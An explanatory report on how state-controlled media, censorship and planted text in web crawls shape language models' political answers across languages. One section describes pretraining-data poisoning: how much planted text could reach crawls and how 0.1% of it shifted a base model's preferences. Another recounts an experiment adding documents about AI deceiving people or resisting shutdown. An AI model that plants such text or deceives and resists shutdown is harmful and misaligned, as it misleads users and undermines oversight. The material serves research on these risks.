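The United States has the most English-language state media pages, with 15.7 million. Russia is second with 8.3 million, and China is tenth with 2.4 million. Ukraine has 160,000, so a model trained on this text gets about 50 Russian state media pages for every Ukrainian one.

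To see how this imbalance affects coverage, Li and colleagues used language models to extract factual statements from a set of Russian and Ukrainian articles by controlled outlets, then sorted the English statements into 1,476 topics. More than 1,100 topics had statements only from Russian outlets. On most topics about Crimea, Russian outlets supplied at least 95% of the statements. The two sides also described the same events differently. For example, a Russian outlet wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia had annexed it. The count leaves out private newspapers and other websites that also cover Crimea, so it does not show that English web text as a whole favours Russia's account. It also does not measure the balance of left- and right-wing views in that text.

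### Why controlled outlets' share rose

Controlled outlets accounted for 39% of the state media pages in English crawls in 2013 and 93% by mid-2025. Most of this increase came in two periods, each with a different cause.

The share jumped from 36% to 60% between two crawls in autumn 2016. The number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent outlets held steady. The crawls were only about a month apart, so Common Crawl probably began to collect more pages from the controlled outlets, rather than the outlets suddenly doubling their output.

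The share then rose from about 70% at the end of 2023 to 81% in early 2024 and 93% by mid-2025. This time, pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while pages from controlled outlets changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to publishers opting out of web crawling, which they can do by placing a file on their websites listing the pages crawlers should avoid. This explanation fits the timing and the fact that the fall was mostly among independent outlets, but the team inferred it from page counts and did not trace individual publishers' decisions.

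Governments have less reason than commercial publishers to keep crawlers out. Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned media have not faced the financial pressures that have weakened newspapers in democracies, and often do not charge readers. Commercial publishers such as the *New York Times* have sued to stop AI companies from using their articles without payment. Publishers that protect their work may unintentionally increase the influence of governments that offer theirs for free.

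The figures also reflect State Media Monitor's 2025 reclassification of the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, so a Voice of America article from 2013 counts as controlled. The agency's outlets supplied about 9.2 million English pages, more than all of Russia's state media. Under the 2022 labels, the share of controlled outlets rises from 33% to 82%. The reclassification raises the figures for every year but adds only about 5 percentage points to the increase.

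The increase looks much smaller as a share of all English pages. State media of both kinds fell from 0.36% of English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025, after a peak of about 0.6% in early 2017. Multiplying these figures by the share of controlled outlets gives the following approximate results:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | Early 2017 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.4% | 0.18% |
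| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets supplied a smaller part of the English web text in 2025 than in 2017. The main change since 2017 is that independent public broadcasters have almost disappeared from it. This could still affect a model's answers about current events, for which news articles are an especially important source. Li and colleagues acknowledge that outlets' share of news pages would be a better basis for comparison than their share of all web pages, but they did not calculate it.

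### Why the estimates for Chinese differ

State media sites supply 0.2% of Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, while 1.64% of Chinese documents in CulturaX overlap with official news. The second figure is higher mainly because it includes text copied onto other websites. Only 12.2% of the matching documents, or 0.2% of all Chinese documents in CulturaX, come from known government or news sites.

The two figures of 0.2% agree partly by coincidence, because they describe different groups of pages in different collections. Waight and colleagues counted matching pages on government sites and on any mainland Chinese news site, including commercial ones. Li and colleagues counted every page on state media sites from any country. About a quarter of their Chinese-language pages came from independent outlets, and others came from state-controlled outlets outside mainland China. China's state media had 419,000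 pages in all languages other than English, which is equivalent to less than 0.07% of the number of Chinese pages in FineWeb-2.

| What the researchers counted | Collection | Share of Chinese pages |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that share wording with scripted or curated news | CulturaX | 1.64% |
| Those of the matching pages that are on known government or news sites | CulturaX | 0.2% |
| All pages on Chinese government and court sites | CulturaX | 1.65% |
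| All pages on known government or mainland news sites | CulturaX | 7.64% |
| Pages on any country's state media sites | FineWeb-2 | 0.2% |
| Pages on China's own state media sites | FineWeb-2 | Less than 0.07% |

Government and court websites make up 1.65% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. A count of media outlets can miss this text, because a ministry's website is not a news organisation. Almost the same share of documents matches the wording of official news, but this is a coincidence, since most of the matching pages are on other sites. The overlap in wording is more useful for studying what a model learns about Chinese politics, because it includes official language that has spread elsewhere. However, it cannot show whether a page repeats that language approvingly.

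### Text that censorship removes

Neither method measures the gaps that censorship leaves in a corpus, whether by removing text or by discouraging people from writing it.

Suppose 100 web pages discuss a protest, and 40 repeat the government's account while 60 criticise it. If censors delete 50 of the critical pages before a crawler collects them, the government's account rises from 40% of the pages to 80%. A model trained on the remaining pages becomes more likely to repeat that account, even though the government has published nothing new. Counting only the pages that repeat the government's account would miss this effect, because there are still 40 of them.

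Deletion can also raise the match rates for sensitive subjects. In this example, the share of pages with official wording doubles because the critical pages were deleted. Deletion could also explain some of the high rates that Waight and colleagues found for documents about leaders and institutions. They could not separate the effects of publishing more official text and deleting other text, because they had no record of what the Chinese web would have contained without censorship.

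The team describe two ways a state shapes training data, censoring material and flooding the web with its own, but they measured only the second. They acknowledge that their collection captures some of the government's direct intervention in the media and almost none of its indirect effects. The 1.64% therefore probably understates the influence of media control on the Chinese text. A more complete estimate would need records of deleted posts or a comparison with similar discussions that censors could not reach.

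### Text planted to influence models

Waight and colleagues believe that governments have so far influenced models mostly unintentionally, through propaganda written for human readers. But governments and other groups could place text online in the hope that developers will train on it.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to estimate that text planted by outsiders on other people's websites could end up in about 0.13% of crawled documents, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of one open corpus. That figure is close to an upper limit because it assumes that someone targets every suitable page.

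The researchers then trained small models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, their largest base model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a model trained without it. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, so most of the effect had disappeared even though the fine-tuning did not target it. In the smallest model, about 40% of the effect remained.

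The experiment shows that a small amount of text can shift a base model without much affecting the finished assistant. But it tested preferences between companies, which may not behave like political views, and its largest model was far smaller than a commercial chatbot. Official Chinese wording is also much more common on the subjects it covers, appearing in up to 24% of documents that mention some political terms. Graf and colleagues expect planted text to be a greater risk in languages with little material online, where the same amount would make up a larger part of the corpus.

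## Does changing the pretraining text change the answers?

In one open corpus, up to 24% of the Chinese web documents on some political subjects share wording with official news. This text can influence a model because pretraining teaches it to give high probabilities to the tokens that come next in its corpus, and so to match the corpus's frequencies.

Suppose a corpus contains many sentences that begin by assessing the same leader, and a share q of them continue favourably. If the model gives a favourable continuation the probability p, its average loss at that point is

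−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)].

The average loss is lowest when p equals q. If 40% of the continuations are favourable, a model that gives praise a probability of 40% has an average loss of 0.67, while one that gives it 60% has a loss of 0.75. Training therefore moves the model's probability towards 40%.

Scripted news changes these frequencies. In an invented example, 24% of the text about a leader is scripted, and 90% of the scripted text is favourable, compared with 40% of everything else. The favourable share of the whole mix is

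0.24 × 90% + 0.76 × 40% = 52%.

Without the scripted text, the favourable share would be 40%. The scripted text makes up less than a quarter of the total, but it raises the favourable share by 12 percentage points to 52%, which changes the majority from critical to favourable.

### Why a real model departs from the mixture

The model predicts each token from everything before it, so a question's wording affects which part of the corpus matters most. If a question uses an official phrase, and 60% of the documents with that phrase are scripted, the favourable share in the example rises to 70%. If the question reads like a discussion forum post, and only 5% of forum text is scripted, the share is 42.5%.

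The way a service chooses tokens can also exaggerate a small difference. If a program always picks the more likely continuation, raising the probability of praise from 40% to 52% would switch it from criticising the leader every time to praising the leader every time.

A document's influence depends on more than its length. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when they express key ideas in very consistent wording, which a model can learn easily, and when the language is rare in the corpus and used mostly in one country.

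A model sometimes gives too little weight to the culture it is asked about. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, studied what OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, wrote about the food and clothing of 110 cultures. They searched the pretraining documents for evidence that the model had memorised a link between each item and the culture. The model produced more memorised items for cultures that appear often in the corpus, and none for some rare ones. It also tended to name extremely common items whatever the culture. A model trained on little text about a small country's politics might similarly repeat whatever account is most common elsewhere. But the team traced answers back to the corpus and did not retrain the model, so their results can't show how the answers would change with different text.

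### Training a model on scripted news

In the third of their six studies, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights, on Chinese documents. They chose this model partly because its original corpus contained very little Chinese and probably almost no state-coordinated media.

The team trained separate copies of the model on three sets of documents:

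- news articles that the government had scripted
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- random Chinese web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, after removing pages that resembled state-coordinated media

They saved each copy after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so the first saved version had been trained on at most about 3.3 million tokens of new text. The researchers then fine-tuned every version and the original model on the same 6,706 general instructions, most of them in English, so that the models could answer questions.

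Each model answered 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's answer and chose the one more favourable to China. It chose the answer from the model further trained on 6,400 examples of scripted news in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. The table summarises translated answers to two of the questions, from the original model and from each copy after training on 64,000 examples.

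| Additional text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| Random web pages | Yes, under the Communist Party | Yes, in a "multi-party system" |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid system | Yes, but some rules are unfair |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country | Yes, and the government punishes misconduct |

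The answers to the first question become more favourable from the top of the table to the bottom. On the second question, the model trained on random web pages gave a more favourable answer than the one trained on unscripted news, and wrongly described the elections as multi-party. A single answer is a poor estimate of a model's average answer, and the model's limited knowledge of Chinese politics may explain some of these answers.

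Training on scripted news in simplified Chinese also changed the model's answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, followed by traditional Chinese and Japanese, then Korean. These writing systems share tokens with simplified Chinese, so changing how the model continues from a token in one language can change its answers in another. English answers about China also became more favourable, but less so. Answers about the five other countries changed much less, which suggests that the training did not simply make answers about all governments more favourable.

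The team obtained similar results with a newer, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and when they changed fewer of the model's weights. However, all three sets had a smaller effect when the team translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese. Commercial developers usually fine-tune their models in several languages, so the main experiment may overstate the effect their users would see.

### What the experiment isolates

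The random web pages show that Chinese text can make a model more favourable to China even without scripted news. Comparing the original model with the one trained on scripted news therefore exaggerates the effect of the scripts. The gap is smaller in the fairer comparison, between scripted and unscripted news.

That comparison probably understates the full effect of media control, because the state also controls the newspapers that published the unscripted articles, and censorship affects ordinary Chinese web pages too. The experiment has no set of Chinese documents written under a free press. It can show that scripting has an effect beyond that of other Chinese text, but not how a model would describe China if the government had never controlled the media.

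The matching was also approximate. Waight and colleagues matched articles by broad categories, such as local politics or business and finance, and acknowledge that matched articles may cover different themes. If scripted articles were more often about Xi Jinping's achievements, for example, some of the difference could come from the subject matter rather than the scripting.

The win rate measures how often the new model's answers are more favourable, but not by how much. Suppose a judge scored favourability from 0 to 100. If the new model scored one point higher on 80% of the questions and one point lower on the rest, its win rate would be 80% but its average score would rise by only 0.6 points. With 20-point differences, the win rate would be the same but the average would rise by 12 points. To address this, the researchers also had GPT-4o rate each answer separately as positive or not.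 Scripted news again produced the largest increase, so the finding does not depend only on head-to-head comparisons.

If the 144 questions were independent, a win rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 6.5 points. The true uncertainty is greater because the questions come from a few templates, such as whether a named leader is a dictator. The team's error bars also cover only the variation between questions, not between repeated training runs.

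The experiment may also exaggerate the influence of scripted news because the model was trained on it last. Neural networks can overwrite what they learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Llama 2's original training data also included little Chinese text to offset the new documents, and the extra training used only scripted news. Commercial models are usually trained on such articles among billions of other documents. Waight and colleagues therefore describe their experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism, and say they do not know how closely it resembles commercial training.

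### Partisan text in English

An earlier experiment with American political text avoids some of these problems. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six text collections of similar size. Three contained news (left-wing, centrist or right-wing), and three contained posts from Reddit communities (left-wing, non-political or right-wing). To avoid creating hateful models, the team removed text that appeared hateful.

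They measured the models' views with the political compass test, which uses responses to 62 statements to give separate social and economic scores from −10 to 10. RoBERTa can't write responses, so they had it fill in a missing word that showed whether it agreed or disagreed. GPT-2 wrote short responses, which another model classified.

Left-wing text generally moved the models to the left, and right-wing text moved them to the right. Training on more English text could not by itself explain movement in both directions, so this is stronger evidence that the content matters than a shift in one direction would be. The largest shift came from left-wing Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03.

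Most of the shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.61. Training for longer and on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes. Feng and colleagues conclude that the leanings a model gets from its original pretraining are hard to change.

The team also split each collection at 20 January 2017, the date of Donald Trump's first inauguration. Models trained on the later text mostly ended up further from the centre than those trained on the earlier text. Feng and colleagues interpret this as an effect of growing polarisation, although the subjects in the news also changed.

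Some of the differences persisted after the researchers fine-tuned several versions of RoBERTa on the same examples to detect hate speech. The version trained on left-wing news scored 89.9 on hate speech against Black people and 87.8 on hate speech against Christians. The version trained on right-wing news scored 88.8 and 89.6. These gaps are small, but the two versions differed only in the partisan text they were trained on.

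Neither model went through post-training as an assistant. The political compass focuses on Western disputes, and critics consider some of its statements vague. The study shows that continued pretraining can move political answers in a predictable direction, but current chatbots may not shift by the same amount.

### Training matched models from scratch

Researchers can train several models from scratch and vary only part of the corpus, so that no one kind of text has the advantage of coming last. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with models of 6.9 billion weights. They varied text about AI, not politics, but the experiment tests how far pretraining text can shape a model's choices before and after post-training.

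Each model was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the team removed most discussion of AI by replacing the 9.3% of the main corpus that a list of blocked terms had flagged. Two others were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles and stories. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, for example by deceiving people or resisting shutdown, and the other's showed them behaving well.

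The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions for an AI assistant. They wrote the invented documents around one set of questions and held back a second set to test whether the effect generalised. The table shows how often the base models chose the harmful action.

| Pretraining text | Questions with related documents | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
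| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding a small amount of text could therefore have a very large effect, but mainly when the text was about good behaviour. Those documents reduced harmful choices by 36 points on the first set, while documents about bad behaviour increased them by only 6 points and made no difference on the second. Each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on advanced chips, so the team could not repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance. This makes the 6-point increase less certain than the 36-point reduction.

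All four models then received the same supervised fine-tuning, on more than two million conversations, and preference optimisation, on 270,000 pairs of answers. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time on the first set, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI also made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary-text model, although it had made more as a base model.

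Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behaviour early in training may make it easier for post-training to correct. If the same were true of politics, a model trained on more propaganda would not necessarily produce more of it after post-training, so researchers would have to test the finished assistant as well as the base model. The results also differ from those of Graf and colleagues, whose experiment on preferences between companies found that ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the effect. How well an effect survives seems to depend on the subject and on what the later training covers.

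### Does late text count for more?

Tice and colleagues also tested whether timing matters by adding invented documents at different stages, including a final round of continued pretraining that made up the last 1% of base training. In the base models, adding documents late had a larger effect than spreading them throughout training.

The gap nearly disappeared after post-training. Models that had read about good behaviour throughout pretraining chose the harmful action 13.2% of the time, and those that read about it only in the final round, in about a tenth as many invented documents, did so 15.2% of the time. Late text therefore seems to have much more influence per token, which supports the concern that Waight and colleagues' experiment overstates what the same quantity of scripted news would do if a developer mixed it in from the start. The effect in commercial models is not necessarily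 small, because their corpora may contain far more scripted news.

The effect of extra training also depends on whether it comes before or after post-training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compares two ways to teach a model new beliefs through invented documents. Researchers often train a finished assistant on the documents. The paper proposes training the base model on them instead, then adding the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant. Both methods instilled the intended beliefs equally strongly, but the second reduced unwanted changes to other beliefs and to the consistency of the model's preferences by more than half on average. It also produced a model closer to one trained on the documents before post-training. Waight and colleagues used this more realistic order, training on news first and on instructions afterwards.

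### Removing or rewriting documents

Another approach is to repeat part of a model's original training with selected documents changed. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewriting History* with OLMo 2, whose developer publishes the training documents, their order and versions of the model saved during training. The team restarted training from a saved version with certain documents replaced, then compared the result with a rerun on the original text. They repeated each run three to five times because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

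In one experiment, the researchers studied simple facts that the model had just learned, such as the capital of France. They replaced documents that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. This made the model less accurate on those facts, but its accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer would give. To stop the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either part, which made up 17% to 44% of the text.

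The model could have learned the rest from earlier documents or by combining facts from several pages. Text that never states an idea directly can help a model learn it. If models learn political views the same way, deleting the pages that most obviously express a view would not remove all of its influence.

A second experiment, closer to the study of political attitudes, altered a social bias with a small, targeted change in wording. Nadkarni and colleagues tested whether the models linked pronouns to jobs according to gender stereotypes. They then changed "he" to "she", or the reverse, in documents that mentioned the stereotyped jobs, and left the rest of the corpus the same. The gap between the models' accuracy on stereotypical and non-stereotypical sentences shrank in both sizes of model, for jobs associated with men and for jobs associated with women.

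Both experiments covered only short stretches of up to 500 steps near the beginning of training, so they do not show how long the changes would last. Neither included post-training. Researchers could still use the method to test political text directly, by replacing scripted articles with other news about the same events and rerunning that part of the training.

Some developers already filter political text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian-language data to reduce state propaganda. It points out that Russian law suppresses views that contradict the government, so pages on some subjects tend to repeat a single position even outside state media. Blocking government websites would not restore the missing views. Measuring the effect of such a filter would require training a second model without it.

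Such comparisons do not necessarily require a separate model for each question. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) combines many experiments in a single pretraining run of a model with about one billion weights. In one experiment, a program repeatedly tested the model on certain fictional facts and used the results to adjust how many paraphrased texts about them to insert. This experiment changed 26 million tokens, or 0.012% of the training data. Researchers could use the same approach to vary the coverage of several invented political disputes at once, if the experiments did not interfere with one another.

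### Models that have read only old text

One drastic way to change a corpus is to exclude everything written after a certain date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM from scratch on 54 billion tokens of English text published between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98% of the tokens came from Harvard Library's digitised books. The model has 7.24 billion weights, and its training made about two and a half passes through the corpus.

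To check whether the model's knowledge really stopped in 1913, the researchers gave it descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. They measured how surprising it found each one by converting L, the next-token loss on that text, into bits per byte:

surprise = L / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

Models trained on old text assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoff dates than to those of earlier events, while the probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on modern text, changed comparatively little across the period. This confirms that the training text limits which events a model rates as likely. But this tests knowledge, and a model's opinions might not follow the same pattern.

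It is difficult to keep modern text out of a historical model's training data. Scanned books can contain library stamps and recent catalogue notes. Talkie, a larger model trained on text from before 1931, correctly named the man who was American president in 1936. Post-training can also introduce modern views, because developers often use a current model to write or judge the example answers. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues built their example answers from old documents, using only words in the source passage and a short list of common function words. Without such precautions, a modern attitude in a historical model might come from post-training rather than from the books.

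Telling a current model to pretend that it is 1913 is not an adequate substitute. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when a later event is only indirectly connected to the question.

Old corpora seem to preserve political associations. *TimeCapsule* (2026) mapped how models internally represent 50 terms from nineteenth-century writing about civilisation and empire. In a model trained on text from that period, "progress" was close to "empire", "conquest" and "missionary". In the modern model ModernBERT, it was close to "improvement" and "machine". The map used t-SNE, which can distort the distances between groups of points. It shows which words a model associates with each other, not whether its answers would favour empire. The two models may also differ in ways other than the age of their training text.

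A controlled comparison would use models of the same design and vary only the cutoff date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several suitable families. One is Ranke-4B, a set of models with four billion weights each and cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Asking them the same questions about colonial rule or Germany would show whether their answers change as text about the world wars enters the corpus. But the newer text would differ in its facts as well as its opinions. Separating the effects of the two would require corpora from different countries that cover the same years and events.

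## Why does one model answer differently in different languages?

When one model answers the same question differently in two languages, the cause could be its pretraining text but not differences between companies. Such gaps between languages are therefore the main indirect evidence that pretraining text shapes commercial models' political answers.

The evidence that training data explains these differences is indirect, because changing the language can also change what the question means, what the model infers about the user, and how post-training affects the answer.

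### How a model keeps languages partly separate

A model represents each token as a list of numbers, then uses its weights to combine those lists and predict the next token. Chinese and English text consist mostly of different tokens. Training on a Chinese sentence about the National People's Congress changes the numbers for its Chinese tokens, which the model does not use when it reads a question in English. The training also changes weights that the model uses for every language, so part of what it learns carries over to English.

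What a model learns in one language carries over more to languages that share tokens with it, as it did from Chinese to Japanese in the experiment with scripted news. Waight and colleagues cite earlier research on other models, which found that some weights mainly affect particular groups of languages, and that models answer factual questions more consistently across two languages when their vocabularies overlap more.

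A model's languages are only partly separate, so the gap between its answers in two languages is a poor measure of how strongly any one kind of text affects them. Suppose state-coordinated media makes a model 20 points more favourable to China in Chinese and 5 points more favourable in English. The gap would be 15 points, which understates the 20-point effect in Chinese. If other Chinese text, by writers with no connection to the government, added another 10 points in Chinese, the gap would be 25 points, which overstates the effect of state-coordinated media.

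### Answers about China in Chinese and English

In their fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 questions in Chinese and English about leaders, institutions and political systems. They translated each Chinese answer into English and each English answer into Chinese. Nine research assistants then read both answers in each pair in the same randomly chosen language, without labels showing which was the original, and picked the one that reflected more positively on the subject of the question.

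On 70 questions about China, an average of 75.3% of the assistants chose the answer that GPT-3.5 had written in Chinese. On 191 questions about other countries, on subjects such as the German parliament, the average was 52.8%, which the team could not distinguish from chance. The team registered their plan before running the experiment, so they are less likely to have chosen the analysis to suit the result.

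Showing the pairs in both languages reduces bias from translation. If translation made an answer sound warmer, it would help the Chinese answer when the pair appeared in English and the English answer when the pair appeared in Chinese, so the errors would tend to cancel out. But translated text often reads awkwardly, so an assistant might have noticed which answer was translated and expected the Chinese one to be kinder to China. The control questions would not reveal this problem, because the assistants had no reason to expect a Chinese answer to be kinder to the German parliament.

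The team then tested four models on 828 prompts about six countries, using an LLM judge instead of the assistants. The table shows how often the judge considered the Chinese answer more favourable on questions about China.

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet: 68.8% | Claude Opus: 88.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5: 72.6% | GPT-4o: 84.0% |

The larger models favoured China in Chinese more consistently, which suggests that poor Chinese is not the cause, since that gap should shrink as models improve. A separate study, *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), found a similar pattern when it tested seven open models in 14 languages with different questions. Larger models had significantly different political positions in more pairs of languages. Larger models memorise more of their training text, which fits the data explanation.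 But they may also be better at inferring who is asking, so the pattern could also come from guesses about the user.

Neither language's answers were clearly more favourable to the United States or Britain. But the Chinese answers also tended to be more favourable to Russia and North Korea. The judge chose them as the more favourable ones 53.5% to 77.8% of the time, depending on the model and country. Chinese state-coordinated media often defends other authoritarian governments, so a model that learned from it could produce this pattern.

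The team also used the same questions to compare models from two companies, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, in the same language. The judge considered DeepSeek's answers more favourable to China on 99% of the prompts, in both Chinese and English. GPT-4o's answers were more favourable on questions about the United States, Germany and Britain.

### Questions from real users

People may not ask chatbots the kinds of questions researchers do, such as whether Xi Jinping is a dictator. For their fifth study, Waight and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their chats. They estimated that about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations began with a prompt about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 such prompts, 46 asked for a piece of writing, often for school or work, and 29 asked for information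 or an opinion. One user asked how to evaluate Li Keqiang, a former premier, and another asked which VPNs the government allows.

The researchers collected 822 WildChat prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, and 130 similar questions from Zhihu and Baidu Zhidao, two Chinese question-and-answer sites. They gave each one to the same four models in Chinese and English. Every model was again more favourable to Xi or the party when prompted in Chinese, so the bias does not depend on the researchers' own wording. The experiment did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

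### Press freedom in 37 countries

If government control of the media causes these gaps, they should appear in other countries with controlled media. Waight and colleagues' sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its national language's speakers. Most text in such a language probably comes from one country, so a single government's control over the media should have a clearer effect than it would in English or Arabic, where text comes from many media systems.

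The team asked the same four models about 134 questions on each country, its institutions and its leaders, in the national language and in English. An LLM judge chose the more favourable answer, and the team compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. The national-language answers were relatively more favourable in countries with less press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam.

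In the countries with the freest media, Claude's answers were about equally favourable in both languages, while the GPT models tended to be less favourable in the national language. The team suggest that competition between news outlets encourages negative coverage. Part of the correlation may therefore come from critical coverage in countries with free media rather than propaganda in countries with controlled media.

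The result held with five other measures of media freedom and censorship, and when the researchers compared each national language with Spanish instead of English. It also held with Chinese, except in Claude Sonnet. But the differences were much smaller for questions about leaders, especially in the Claude models, which the researchers attribute to Claude's reluctance to discuss political figures.

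Waight and colleagues have since repeated the audit with current models and found that the pattern has persisted through two years of new releases. Across 38 countries, the less free a country's press was, the more a model tended to favour the government in the national language (a correlation of −0.89 with press freedom). Every current model they tested was also still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

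A correlation of −0.89 means that the countries lie close to a straight line, but it does not show how large the gaps are or what causes them. Press freedom tends to accompany democracy and wealth. People in some countries with controlled media may also sincerely approve of their governments, and a model could learn that approval from ordinary web pages without any state news in its training data. The media-control explanation predicts this correlation, but widespread national pride could produce it too.

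### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

A government's views also circulate in languages other than its own. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) tested how answers about the war in Ukraine vary around the world. In September 2026 he asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 112 languages how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war. He repeated each question ten times in each language, which produced 67,200 scores.

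The statements formed ten pairs. On sanctions, for example, one described Western sanctions against Russia as unjustified and the other described them as justified. Chupilkin calculated a balance for each language:

balance = average agreement with the pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements.

The balance ranges from −100 to 100. If a model gave the pro-Russian statements an average of 20 and the pro-Ukrainian ones an average of 70, its balance would be −50. Subtracting one average from the other also corrects for a tendency to agree with everything in a particular language, which would raise both averages equally.

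| Language | Average balance of the three models |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango | −27.3 |

The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, including Russian, but how strongly they leaned depended on the language. The lean was weakest in Sango, a national language of the Central African Republic.

Chupilkin then gave each country the average balance of its official languages and compared these averages with three measures of national attitudes. In countries whose balance leaned more towards Russia, the public tended to view Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries), and the government tended to give Ukraine less support in United Nations votes (0.38 across 183 countries) and less aid relative to the size of the economy (−0.71 across 41 donors).

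Many countries share a language, so they are not independent observations. When Chupilkin combined countries with identical sets of languages, all three correlations became slightly stronger. They also changed little when he left out any one pair of statements, and they had the same direction in all three models. One company's policy or one badly chosen statement is therefore unlikely to have produced the pattern.

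Chupilkin suggests that propaganda may have entered the training data through multilingual text, but he did not trace any of it. His results also fit the simpler explanation that text in each language reflects the opinions of the people who write it. Swedish newspapers and forums probably contain more support for Ukraine than Chinese ones, and a model could learn this difference without any government campaign.

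Russian state media alone does not easily explain the models' answers in Russian. The Russian balance is just 3 points above the country average of −47.9, and the Mandarin balance is slightly more Russia-leaning. Most of the 25.5-point gap between Russian and Ukrainian comes from how strongly the models support Ukraine in Ukrainian. One possible reason the Russian balance is not higher is that people outside Russia's control, including many Ukrainians and exiled journalists, also write in Russian.

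### The same events in opposing languages

The text available in Russian differs from the text available in Ukrainian. Li and colleagues compared statements about Crimea in articles from state-controlled Russian and Ukrainian outlets, each writing in its own country's language. Russian outlets supplied 96% of the statements about the bridge that Russia built to the peninsula and 65% of those about the 2014 referendum. Ukrainian outlets supplied 68% of those about the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars. Training on these articles exposes a model to different subjects in each language, as well as different opinions.

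*The Language You Ask In* (Smirnov, 2026) shows how such differences can appear in a longer answer. In January 2026, Smirnov asked ChatGPT 5.2 to analyse a statement that Ukrainian civic groups had addressed to the newly elected president, Volodymyr Zelensky, in May 2019. The statement listed "red lines" that the groups did not want the new government to cross. Smirnov gave the model the same document in two conversations, but asked his questions in Russian in one and in Ukrainian in the other.

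Both analyses correctly identified the date, the kinds of groups that signed and Zelensky's 73% share of the vote. But the Russian analysis called the signatories a "quasi-elite" and the document a "manifesto of limited sovereignty". The Ukrainian one called them a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" and treated their demands as a normal democratic check on power.

Smirnov considers training data the most plausible cause, because Russian state media and allied outlets produce much of the Russian text about Ukrainian civic groups. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) describes the denial of Ukrainian statehood as a core element of Russian state media. But Smirnov also suggests that the people who rated ChatGPT's Russian and Ukrainian answers during post-training may have had different politics. He held only one conversation in each language, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The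 quotations are therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT consistently frames its answers differently in the two languages.

Researchers have found that models' answers also differ between the languages of opposing sides in other conflicts. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT* (2025), Steinert and Kazenwadel compared the death tolls ChatGPT gave when asked in Arabic and Hebrew, and in Turkish and Kurdish. The language affected the estimates, so the problem extends to factual claims as well as tone and word choice. For the BorderLines project (2024), Li, Haider and Callison-Burch asked models which country a disputed territory belongs to, in the languages of the countries that claim it. Waight and colleagues cite the project as evidence that models answer inconsistently across languages.

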